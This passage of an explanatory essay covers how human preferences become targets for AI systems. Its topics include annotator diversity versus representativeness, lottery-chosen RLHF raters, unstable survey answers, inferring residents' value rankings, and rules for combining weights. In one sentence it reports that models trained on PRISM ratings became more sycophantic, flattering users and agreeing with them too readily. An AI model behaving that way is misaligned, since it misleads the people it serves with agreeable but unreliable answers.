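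| Authority | A random, representative group | "Which values should the ministry take into account?" | As something to settle fairly | Use a rule people can accept as fair, such as a majority vote |

Axies fits the second row best. Its annotators try to work out what the writers care about, and their experience with values research is relevant to that task. But evidence from three similar people is weaker than it looks. If each annotator interprets a comment correctly 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three will be right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven 92 per cent. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites as a reason to use more annotators. The improvement disappears if everyone makes the same mistake, which is more likely when they have similar backgrounds. Axies also benefits little at the reading stage,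 because usually only one annotator sees each comment.

Annotators can be right or wrong about whether a writer cares about the north waiting for the rest of the country, but evidence can't settle whether solidarity deserves its own entry or belongs under "fairness", because both lists could describe the same comments accurately. Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and there is no independent standard, designers should either have annotators extend the designers' judgment or give the annotators authority. A ministry could therefore decide for itself how detailed a list it needs or let representatives of the public decide, whereas in Axies three researchers made that decision.

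The three researchers could not claim to draw up their list on the public's behalf, because nobody chose them at random from the population and they did not resemble it. Adding a fourth or fifth researcher wouldn't change this. Even a carefully selected group of three can't be half women, let alone also match the population in age, education and region. A handful of experts can give a ministry good evidence about what citizens wrote, but the ministry shouldn't present their list as one that citizens have approved.

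Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate tasks, each organised for its own role, and warns against mixing requirements that conflict. For example, developers who want annotators to represent the public defeat their own purpose if they dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. Annotators told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may also not know whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own opinion. The Axies instructions for reading comments are clearer, because annotators have to identify the values of the person who wrote each comment. The task is less clear when a group merges its lists, because its members could aim for the most accurate description, the most useful list for a policymaker, or the one they think citizens would choose.

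### Diverse or representative?

As Coyne explains, a diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative one roughly matches the make-up of the population. A pool can have either quality without the other, but calls for better annotator pools often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose 1 per cent of adults live in nursing homes and a ministry selects 50 adults at random to discuss the lockdown. The chance that none of them lives in a nursing home is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Residents' proportional share of the panel would be half a seat. If the ministry wanted to know what the visiting ban was like for residents, it would do better to invite five of them deliberately. The panel would then be more diverse but less representative, since residents would have ten times their proportional share of the seats.

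Diversity matters more than representativeness for identifying values. Coyne argues that often only the people in a situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. The argument draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. One resident may be enough to get a value onto the list. Representativeness matters more when people weigh the listed values against each other, because five residents out of 50 would then have too much influence over the result. The ministry could correct for this by counting each resident's answer as a tenth of a vote.

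If annotators are only extending the designers' judgment, neither quality is needed. A company that wants contractors to apply its own policy doesn't need them to resemble the population, though others may object to the policy.

Survey methods can improve a pool. Xu and colleagues suggest first defining the population the system is for, then setting quotas for different groups and recruiting through several channels to reach people whom one channel would miss. They also want datasets to include each annotator's labels instead of only the average, so that others can see who disagreed. They point to a similar practice in law, where a court issues one binding judgment but also records the dissenting opinions. A group making a value list could easily publish its members' individual lists alongside the merged one, so that readers could see whether anyone had listed solidarity. It could also explain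 why it dropped or combined each value.

### Choosing annotators by lot

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether a more representative pool of annotators changes a language model. Its method comes from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery (sortition). The lottery used quotas so that the panel would roughly match US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Among the lotteries that met these quotas, the researchers used one that made the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

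The raters came from PRISM, a public dataset that records people's preferences between model answers along with their demographic details. The researchers drew 145 of its 1,394 raters and used the panel in two ways:

- **Hard Panel** trains the model only on the preferences of the 145 people drawn.
- **Soft Panel** trains it on everyone's preferences but weights each person by their chance of selection.

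For example, suppose a pool has three young people and one older person, and a panel of two must contain one of each. The older person is certain to be chosen, and each young person has a one-in-three chance. Soft Panel therefore gives the older person a weight of 1 and each young person a weight of 1/3, so the three young people together count as much as the older one.

In general, Soft Panel trains the model to minimise

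(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / *k*

where πᵢ is person *i*'s chance of selection, *k* is the size of the panel, and Lᵢ is the model's average error in reproducing that person's preferences. Using the average means that someone who compared 100 pairs of answers has no more influence than an equally weighted person who compared ten. Sana and colleagues proved that this formula equals the average of Hard Panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw.

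To test the results, the researchers used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total, and then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

| Comparison | How often the first model's answer ranked higher |
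|---|---|
| Hard Panel and all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel and PRISM's own US sample of 230 raters | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel and all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |

Choosing raters by lot helped, but the results don't show that representativeness was the main reason. Hard Panel did much better than Soft Panel, even though they have the same objective on average and should have performed about equally well if matching the population explained the gains. Hard Panel's raters supplied only 5,737 comparisons, compared with 57,750 from the full pool, and every model trained for the same number of steps. Hard Panel was therefore trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the model that used all raters was trained on each one twice. Sana and colleagues checked whether this repetition mattered by training the models with smaller datasets for fewer steps. The order stayed the same and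 the gaps shrank slightly, so repetition doesn't seem to explain everything. They also used only one panel, and the 145 people in it may have been unusually helpful. A panel of the same size drawn without quotas would help separate these explanations, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

Soft Panel is a cleaner test because it uses the same comparisons as the unweighted model, and its advantage was only two percentage points over an even split. This gain may not come entirely from demographics, since Soft Panel also stops people who made many comparisons from having more influence.

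The panel's quotas were American, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because the researchers drew from PRISM's international pool to find enough people who fitted the quotas. A religious, married, middle-aged person in Britain can fill an American quota without sharing the views of a similar person in Texas. Sana and colleagues describe quotas as imperfect proxies for values and acknowledge that an AI judge can be biased too.

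Sortition-weighted RLHF changes whose preferences train the model, but it doesn't identify the values behind them. To build a value list, a ministry could use a lottery to choose a mini-public, a group of roughly 15 to 100 citizens who study and discuss an issue before giving advice. Experts could draft the list from the comments, and the mini-public could then add missing values, separate any the experts had merged, and reject any it didn't recognise. The experts would provide evidence about the comments, leaving citizens to make the choices that evidence can't settle.

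The main drawback of mini-publics is the time they take. According to Mouter and colleagues, Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion took more than a year to reach its final recommendations, and a US project on pandemic influenza took eight months from planning to report, although the deliberation lasted only one month. The Dutch lockdown consultation took four weeks from first brainstorm to results. A town planning its energy supply for the next 20 years can wait for a mini-public. A ministry that must decide on a lockdown within a month probably can't, but it could still show the draft list to a few dozen respondents and ask what was missing.

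### Do the designers stay in control?

A sceptic might say that a representative panel makes the system look democratic without giving citizens any real power. The designers choose the context, write the instructions, set the quotas and decide how to combine the answers. They also pay the annotators and can end the project.

Coyne replies that organisations can create roles with real authority over them. Governments, for example, set up agencies that supervise them or make decisions independently. An AI developer could likewise choose the procedure in advance and accept what the annotators decide, even when it disagrees with them.

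This shows that designers can give up some control, but not that they have done so. An independent agency usually has legal protection, while a company can discard a panel's answers without telling anyone. Coyne concedes that designers rarely consent explicitly to annotators' authority. The paper also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which developers claim to follow experts or the public while keeping most of the control. If the system causes harm, the blame appears to fall partly on people who had little power to prevent it. A ministry would do something similar if it called an Axies list "the citizens' values" and blamed citizens for a policy based on it.

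A commitment would be more convincing if the ministry published it before the panel met. The ministry could specify which decisions belong to the panel and promise to explain publicly any change it makes to the list. It could also let the panel question the context, for instance by asking for another option or a separate consultation with healthcare workers. Otherwise, citizens would be choosing among values already shaped by the options other people had set.

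The Dutch lockdown consultation was advisory, and most participants seem to have been content with this. Overall, 69 per cent thought the government should give more weight to scientists' advice than to citizens', and only 5 per cent thought the reverse. The figures in *Leaving the Smart Lock Down Together* show that, among those who answered, about 10 per cent of the panel and 4 per cent of volunteers favoured putting citizens first. But the question didn't separate facts from values. Someone may trust epidemiologists to forecast how many people nursing-home visits would infect, yet still want residents and their families to have a say in whether the visits are worth that risk.

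## Do people's answers show values they hold?

A panel can match the population perfectly and still give answers that reveal little about what its members value. Most people will answer a survey question even if they have never thought about the subject. In April 2020, for example, someone might have had no view on whether the northern provinces should reopen first until they saw the question. Better recruitment can't solve this problem. It affects the people who write comments, the annotators who judge those comments and anyone who later weighs the values on a list.

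In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether people's answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They focus on RLHF but extend the argument to any use of human judgments as a standard. They divide answers into four kinds. In each example below, one annotator rated the same AI reply more than once on a scale from 1 to 100.

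| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference; the person answers because the task requires it | An ordinary reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret the answer with caution |
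| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task, or a person who misread it | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, although it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person got 63 and 85 | Use it, and preserve differences between people |

The categories overlap. Someone may firmly believe that family contact matters and still have to make up an answer on the spot when asked in a survey how many infections it is worth.

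### What survey researchers and psychologists found

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65 per cent took the same side both times, when random answers would have produced 50 per cent. One explanation is that 30 per cent of people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. All of the first group and half of the second would then match their earlier answers, which makes 65 per cent. Converse found that a model with these two groups almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, but fitted the other questions less well.

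Unstable answers don't prove that people have no opinion. Zaller and Feldman (1992) reported that only about half of people gave the same answer when interviewers asked them again. They argued that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. For example, someone who values protecting nursing home residents from both loneliness and infection, but hasn't settled which matters more, might support visits one day and oppose them the next.

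People may also construct a preference while answering, so the answer depends on how they are asked. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino that offered people two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Of the people who chose the first bet, 87 per cent nevertheless set a higher selling price on the second. They seem to have looked mainly at the chances when choosing and at the amounts when setting a price. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences this way when a decision is complex or unfamiliar.

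The third line of research concerns measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. *‘Black Conservatism’ and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts*, published by the Stanford research centre CDDRL, summarises an example from the political scientist Hakeem Jefferson. In 2016, the correlation between Americans' party and whether they called themselves liberal or conservative was 0.73 among White respondents and 0.001 among Black respondents. Jefferson found that many Black respondents were unfamiliar with the two labels, and that those who knew them well overwhelmingly identified as liberal Democrats. The low correlation could therefore be misread as showing that many Black Democrats were conservatives who voted against their own ideology.

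People can also interpret the same word on a value list differently. If some residents take "safety" to mean avoiding infection and others take it to mean a secure income, the average weight for safety describes neither group. Asking again won't reveal the problem, because each group will interpret the word the same way again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing annotators about what they think the criteria mean.

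### Tests on two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. One was PRISM, from which Sana and colleagues drew their raters. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

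In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, but only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply to the same prompt. Most of the others paired two different replies, which may well have deserved different scores. In 44 of the 65, the model was also the same. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

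These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers sorted only the inconsistent cases. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, but PRISM participants rated several replies side by side, so they might have scored a plain "Hi there!" high next to a clumsy reply and low next to a warmer one.

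No one in the PluriHarms study rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's scores on seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three of the pairs differed only in wording. On these, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

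Such large gaps were much more common for the reactor requests (24 per cent) than for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5 per cent). Someone who knows little about reactors might think maximising power is an ordinary engineering aim. Their scores would reflect that lack of knowledge and be weak evidence of whether they value safety. A single researcher also decided which requests were equivalent.

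People's general aims may be more stable than their ratings of particular replies. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The same people then talked to four models, rated them and ranked them. The highest-rated model was also the highest-ranked in only 69 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The 92 per cent figure may be high because people readily agree with their own words, and the 69 per cent figure may be low because those who switched favourites liked two models almost equally.

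### Does filtering remove noise or people with mixed views?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of requests and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100, but the details in their appendix support a weaker claim.

For this test, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme:

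inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random selection. The researchers then split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half's ratings were 13 points higher on average than the other half's, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

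To see how labels changed, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 requests (7 per cent). The published 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of the two. Labels were also easy to reverse in this dataset because Li and colleagues had aimed for 64 per cent of the requests to be of roughly medium harmfulness.

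A larger problem is that careful judgment can look like inconsistency on this measure. Li and colleagues had a language model write requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme contains five requests about self-harm, from a question about warning signs to a demand for instructions. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates them all 90. The second annotator's ratio is 0, the best possible score, although the first drew finer distinctions. The first annotator's average is also lower, at 50 instead of 90. This could partly explain why the annotators who seemed more consistent also seemed stricter.

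Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove careless people, people with mixed views and people who pay close attention to each request. One way to tell careless annotators from careful ones would be to check whether their ratings rise with the requests' intended harm level, since only careful annotators' ratings should. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering might not exclude any particular demographic group. It would still favour people with a stricter view of harm, and they leave open whether filtering would produce a better model.

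Filtering would be even harder to justify when the aim is to identify values. If someone is torn between residents' loneliness and their risk of infection, that is good evidence that both values matter in decisions about nursing homes. Unstable answers cause more trouble in the next step, estimating how much weight that person gives each value, because the weights may change from week to week.

### A context-specific value or a framing effect?

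Ghafouri and colleagues describe constructed preferences as unstable across contexts. But people who hold context-specific values should also answer differently in different contexts, so someone whose answers change may be responding to what matters in each situation or may have no settled view.

Slovic sets out two principles that help separate these cases: a preference should not depend on how someone describes the options, and it should not depend on the method of asking. A framing effect breaks the first because the answer changes while the options stay the same, whereas a context-sensitive answer changes because the situation is different.

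It can be hard to say whether the situation has changed. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a price on each. Forty-one per cent chose the air but gave the computer the higher price. Slovic suggests that choosing brings nobler reasons to mind, while pricing makes people think of what computers cost. They were considering the same two improvements both times, so it is unclear whether choosing and pricing were separate contexts, one calling for a citizen's answer and the other for a shopper's.

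Three questions would help to distinguish a context-specific value from a framing effect:

1. Does the person give about the same answer when someone repeats the question in the same context?
2. Does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the facts alone?
3. When the answer changes between contexts, does it change only with features that the person would accept as relevant?

The first two resemble tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. The third is needed because a context-specific value is supposed to change with the context.

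Ruth, an invented respondent whose father lives in a nursing home, rates from 0 to 100 how much each value should count in a lockdown decision.

| Value and decision | First answer | Same question three weeks later | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family contact, for nursing-home visits | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Family contact, for reopening cafés | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| Solidarity, for reopening the north first | 75 | 72 | 30 |
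| Freedom, for exempting people with immunity | 85 | 25 | 60 |

Ruth's answers about family contact pass the first two tests, and they differ by about 45 points between nursing homes and cafés. She explains that café customers can meet their relatives elsewhere, while her father can't leave the building. An interviewer can check this by describing a home where residents may see visitors in the garden. Her explanation is believable if her rating falls to 50 for that home but doesn't change when the interviewer changes only the home's name. A system that used one rating for both decisions would misrepresent her, whether the weight she gives family contact changes or only the amount at stake.

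Ruth's answers about solidarity are stable over time but change with the wording. The original question mentioned "special treatment for the north", while the new one proposed to "start where infections are lowest". If Ruth sees both answers and says the first phrase simply annoyed her, the difference is a framing effect. But she might say the phrase reminded her of the sacrifices people elsewhere would have to keep making. Then it drew her attention to something she considers relevant, and a fairer question would mention both the sacrifices and the low infection rate. Repeating the original question would not have revealed that the wording mattered, because the same wording can affect her answer in the same way every time.

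Her answers about freedom fail the first test. If she gave no reasons either time, she may have no real view on immunity. But if she first wrote that healthy people have a right to go out, and later that exemptions would divide society, then freedom and social unity both belong on the list of values. The researchers should also record that she hasn't settled which matters more to her.

The third test is the weakest because it relies partly on Ruth's own explanation, which she could make up as easily as a rating. It is also the most expensive, since someone has to interview her. Repeating questions is cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost another $250. They also suggest adding an "unsure" option, so that people like Ruth don't have to invent a number.

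### Can reflection help?

When people judge quickly, they may reward things they would reject if they thought for longer. Kirk and colleagues found that training models on PRISM ratings made them more sycophantic (more prone to flatter users and agree with them too readily). Participants also gave higher ratings to conversations with more sycophantic replies, even after the researchers accounted for length. Some of these people probably wouldn't choose flattery as an aim for AI, although the researchers didn't ask them.

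People might give answers they are more willing to stand by if they had more time and information and could compare reasons. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic made a similar case in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature. They argued that because most people have never put a price on a wetland, such a survey has to work as "a kind of tutorial" that helps people form a value rather than uncovering one they already hold. They recommended having people consider each aspect of a decision separately before combining them. Ruth could think about loneliness, infection and fairness to other regions one at a time, see which policy her answers imply, and revise any answers she no longer agrees with. A mini-public could do this as a group, after hearing from nurses and from people in the north.

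Anyone who helps people form their values also influences what those values turn out to be. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher MacLean about doctors who explain the options and leave the decision to the patient. If the explanation helps to create the patient's preference, the doctor has influenced the decision even though the patient made it. MacLean thought that doctors should exert this influence consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules. A facilitator who chooses the speakers and writes the briefing for a mini-public is in the same position.

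More consistent answers wouldn't prove that reflection had uncovered what people valued all along. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in the betting experiments by repeating the task, giving feedback and harshly penalising inconsistency. The participants may have worked out which bet they preferred, or only learned to avoid the penalty. Likewise, Ruth might give steady, well-argued answers after three weekends of discussion because she has adopted the organisers' way of thinking.

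A ministry could test for this by running several groups on the same question, with different facilitators and briefings, and asking the members again six months later. If the groups reached similar priorities, the guidance would be less likely to have created them. If each group followed its own facilitator, the results would reflect the facilitators more than the public. Groups could also reach different priorities for good reasons. Slovic allows that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. The ministry would then have several defensible lists, and it should publish each one with the briefing that led to it.

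## How does a list of values become a target for a system?

Suppose a town wants software to rank its energy plans by a list of values that includes cost-effectiveness, self-determination and the landscape. A few large wind farms might be cheap and leave most of the landscape untouched, but give residents little say. The town can't tell from the list alone whether that is a good trade, because the list contains no weights. Someone has to estimate how much each resident cares about each value, combine the residents' weights into a target for the town, and judge how well each plan serves each value.

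### Inferring one person's priorities

The town could ask people to rank the values, or it could infer each person's ranking from their choices and written reasons, as Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) did in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*. They used the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 876 residents gave at least one reason for how they divided their 100 points. The values came from a list of 18 that four other annotators had drawn up from the explanations, not from Axies. Siebert and colleagues kept the five that came up at least 250 times, which simplified the calculations but left out the other 13.

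Researchers can infer someone's values from points only if they know which values each option serves. Siebert and colleagues counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mentioned the value. A person's score for a value is then the sum of the points they gave to the options it is relevant to.

Femke, an invented resident, gives 30 points to having the municipality take the lead, 40 to having residents generate their own energy, 10 to the market and 20 to a few large sites. She explains only the 40 points, writing that people should decide for themselves.

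| Value | Options she chose that it is relevant to | Score from her points | Score after reading her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All four | 100 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | Municipality, residents, large sites | 90 | 50 |
| Leadership | Municipality, residents, market | 80 | 40 |
| Cooperation | Municipality, residents, market | 80 | 40 |
| Self-determination | Municipality, residents | 70 | 70 |

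If we judge Femke only by her points, she cares least about self-determination, even though her favourite option is the one most closely tied to it. Cost-effectiveness ranks first, as it would for every resident, because it is relevant to all six options.

The method therefore gives her reason priority. It assumes that the four values she didn't mention didn't influence her choice of that option, so it takes the 40 points away from them, which moves self-determination from last place to first. Siebert and colleagues base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide, so it should appear in their explanations.

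Two more rules deal with other conflicts. If Femke had given leadership as her reason for one option and self-determination as her reason for another, the method would stop counting self-determination towards the first option and leadership towards the second. If two values have the same score but she mentions only one, that one ranks higher.

The method's weak point is that people leave things out. Femke may not mention that energy should be affordable because she thinks it's obvious, and her silence would then count as a sign that cost didn't affect her choice.

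To test the rankings, two evaluators familiar with the consultation read residents' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. In 269 cases, both evaluators judged the same pair, and they agreed in 122 (45 per cent, a kappa of 0.247). In those 122 cases, the three rules together matched the evaluators' judgment 3.31 times as often as the points alone did.

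*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower figure of 2.64 for the same comparison. Its table of relevant values differs in one place from the 2022 version, which counted cooperation as relevant to the large sites even though only 17 explanations mentioned it, below the threshold of 20. Correcting this may account for some of the difference between the two figures.

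Either figure is an improvement on a weak alternative, since rankings based on the points alone put cost-effectiveness first for everyone. Simply counting how often a person mentioned each value did almost as well as the full method, so most of the gain came from using the explanations. The evaluators had also read the explanations, and nobody asked the residents to check the rankings. The test therefore shows that the method's rankings resemble a human reader's, but not that either set reflects what the residents value. Since two informed readers disagreed more often than not, a council should treat the ranking inferred for any one resident as a rough guess.

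### Asking people about the conflicts

The obvious remedy for a mismatch between a person's choice and their explanation is to ask them about it. Suppose someone supports a solar subsidy that most people associate with sustainability, but writes only about saving money. If the software misread the explanation, the person can correct it. If the choice and the reason do reflect different values, the person may want to change the choice or explain it further.

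Few people will answer many follow-up questions, so Liscio and colleagues looked for a way to decide whom to ask first. Their program ranks each person's values twice, once from points and once from reasons, and selects the people whose two rankings differ most. The distance between the rankings goes up by 2 for each pair of values in opposite order and by 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20, and the average resident scored 8.

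A simulation tested the idea. A Dutch language model learned to label explanations with values, starting with those of 10 per cent of the participants. Each round simulated asking another 39 people by looking up the labels that annotators had already given to their explanations. Choosing people by the size of the conflict worked no better than choosing them at random or choosing the explanations the model labelled with the least confidence.

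One likely reason is that the program mostly picked people who had written very little. Someone who mentions only one value leaves the other four tied. Those four form six pairs, which add 6 to the distance if all four rank differently by points, even when nothing the person wrote conflicts with their choices. A better measure would ignore pairs that the person never wrote about.

The simulation tested whom to ask, so it is still unclear how much asking helps. To find out, researchers would need to show residents their inferred rankings, let them make corrections, and check a few weeks later whether they still accept the result.

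### Combining many people's weights

Once each person has weights, the town needs a rule for combining them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a whole family of rules, and *Finding our common moral values* (2025) describes theirs as the only method for aggregating value systems proposed up to then. For each value, it looks for the group weight *s* that minimises

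(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *s*|ᵖ + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *s*|ᵖ + … + *w*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *s*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

where *x*ᵢ is the weight that person *i* gives the value and *w*ᵢ is that person's influence. The number *p* determines how much large disagreements count. At *p* = 1, the rule minimises the total distance between the group's weight and everyone's own, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian. At *p* = 2, it gives the ordinary average. As *p* grows towards infinity, only the largest distance matters, and they call this egalitarian because it does the most for whoever is furthest from the result.

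Suppose three people with equal influence give safety weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| What the rule minimises | Group's weight | Total distance | Largest distance | Group's weight if the third person reports 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance (*p* = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Squared distance (*p* = 2) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Largest distance (*p* → ∞) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

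The utilitarian rule picks the middle person's weight, so it doesn't matter how far below 0.8 the third person's weight is. The egalitarian rule picks the midpoint between the two extremes, so the middle person has no influence.

The egalitarian method in the last column protects outliers, but it also lets one person shift the result by exaggerating. The third person wants 0.1 but can lower the egalitarian result from 0.5 to 0.45 by reporting 0.0. Exaggeration also moves the average, but that effect shrinks as the group grows. Among 1,000 people, the same lie would lower the average by 0.0001, while the egalitarian result would still fall by 0.05 if the liar's true weight was the lowest. In 2023, Liscio and colleagues warned that a single false report could significantly change an egalitarian consensus. The person at 0.9 could respond by reporting 1.0, which would bring the result back to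 0.5, but it would then depend entirely on two false reports.

An outlier may not need protection. The person who gives safety 0.1 could be a frail resident who would rather see family than avoid infection, or a healthy investor who wants the shops open. The rule treats them alike because it uses only their numbers.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied the rules to 795 residents' rankings from the energy consultation, which they had estimated using Siebert and colleagues' method. Position 1 is the top of the ranking and 5 is the bottom.

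| Rule | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| *p* = 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| *p* = 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| *p* → ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The fully egalitarian result is useless to a council because every value has the same midpoint, 3. Among the 795 people, each value apparently had someone who ranked it first and someone who ranked it last.

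The utilitarian rule failed in a different way when Lera-Leri and colleagues used it to combine residents' views on which values each option served. It returned zero for every pairing of a value with an option, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the residents. The average was more informative, showing, for example, that 45 per cent of residents linked leadership to having the municipality take charge.

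The 2022 paper shows how few people can determine an egalitarian result. It compared 34 European countries on "religiosity", measured by the share of people who said religion was important in their lives. Georgia had the highest share, at 0.94, and Czechia the lowest, at 0.22, so the egalitarian consensus was 0.58. The other 32 countries could have had any shares between 0.22 and 0.94 without changing that consensus.

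Weighting countries by population did not change that result, although it lowered the utilitarian one from 0.504 to 0.444. The formula raises each weight *w*ᵢ to the power 1/*p*, so the weighting factors all approach 1 as *p* grows. If a ministry reweighted a skewed sample to match the population and then used the egalitarian rule, it would lose the correction.

Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest plotting how the result changes with *p* before choosing one. For the energy rankings, the result was about equally far from both extremes when *p* was near 3. A council can use such a plot to see whether a rule will flatten everything to 3, but not to determine how much the majority should give up for people with unusual views. Whoever sets *p* makes that moral choice and should acknowledge it openly.

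### Several agreements instead of one

For the three people who weighted safety at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a compromise of 0.5 is far from what any of them wants. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form groups and give each group its own weights. Each person has a tolerance, which is how far an agreement may be from their own view. The procedure, simplified to weights alone, is as follows:

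1. Link any two people whose weights differ by less than both of their tolerances.
2. Move each person's weights a little towards those of the people they are linked to, and a little back towards what they originally wanted.
3. Check the links again, dropping pairs that are now too far apart and adding pairs that have come close enough.
4. Repeat until everyone in each linked group has the same weights.

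With a tolerance of 0.3, the people at 0.9 and 0.8 would form a group and the person at 0.1 would be alone. The pair would settle on 0.88 instead of the average, 0.85, because the method assumes that people resist changes more strongly on values they rate highly. It divides each person's squared distance from the agreement by (1 − their weight)², which is 0.01 for the person at 0.9 and 0.04 for the person at 0.8. The person at 0.9 therefore counts four times as much, and (4 × 0.9 + 0.8)/5 = 0.88. This gives people another reason to exaggerate, at least as long as they stay within the others' tolerance.

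Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the value systems of 876 residents from the energy consultation. It produced 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups at four tolerances, ordered from strictest to loosest. The researchers preferred the eight-group version. One of those groups ranked the option of becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first and another ranked it last, a conflict that a single consensus would have hidden.

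The number of groups depends heavily on the tolerance, which the researchers set from the typical distances between participants without asking the residents for their own tolerances. Most people were in one large group and many of the other groups contained a single person, so the 45 groups don't represent 45 schools of thought.

The paper reports that people's values were closer to their group's than to a single consensus. But a close match is easier to get with smaller groups, and a person in a group of one would match it perfectly. Asking residents whether they recognise their group's priorities as their own would be a stronger test.

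Separate targets suit a system that can treat people differently, such as an assistant that advises each household on solar panels. They help less in deciding whether to build a wind farm, because one decision applies to everyone. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if like-minded residents live near each other. They also mention marketing and election campaigns aimed at particular groups, uses that residents may not have had in mind when they explained their choices to the council.

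### Weights that change with the context

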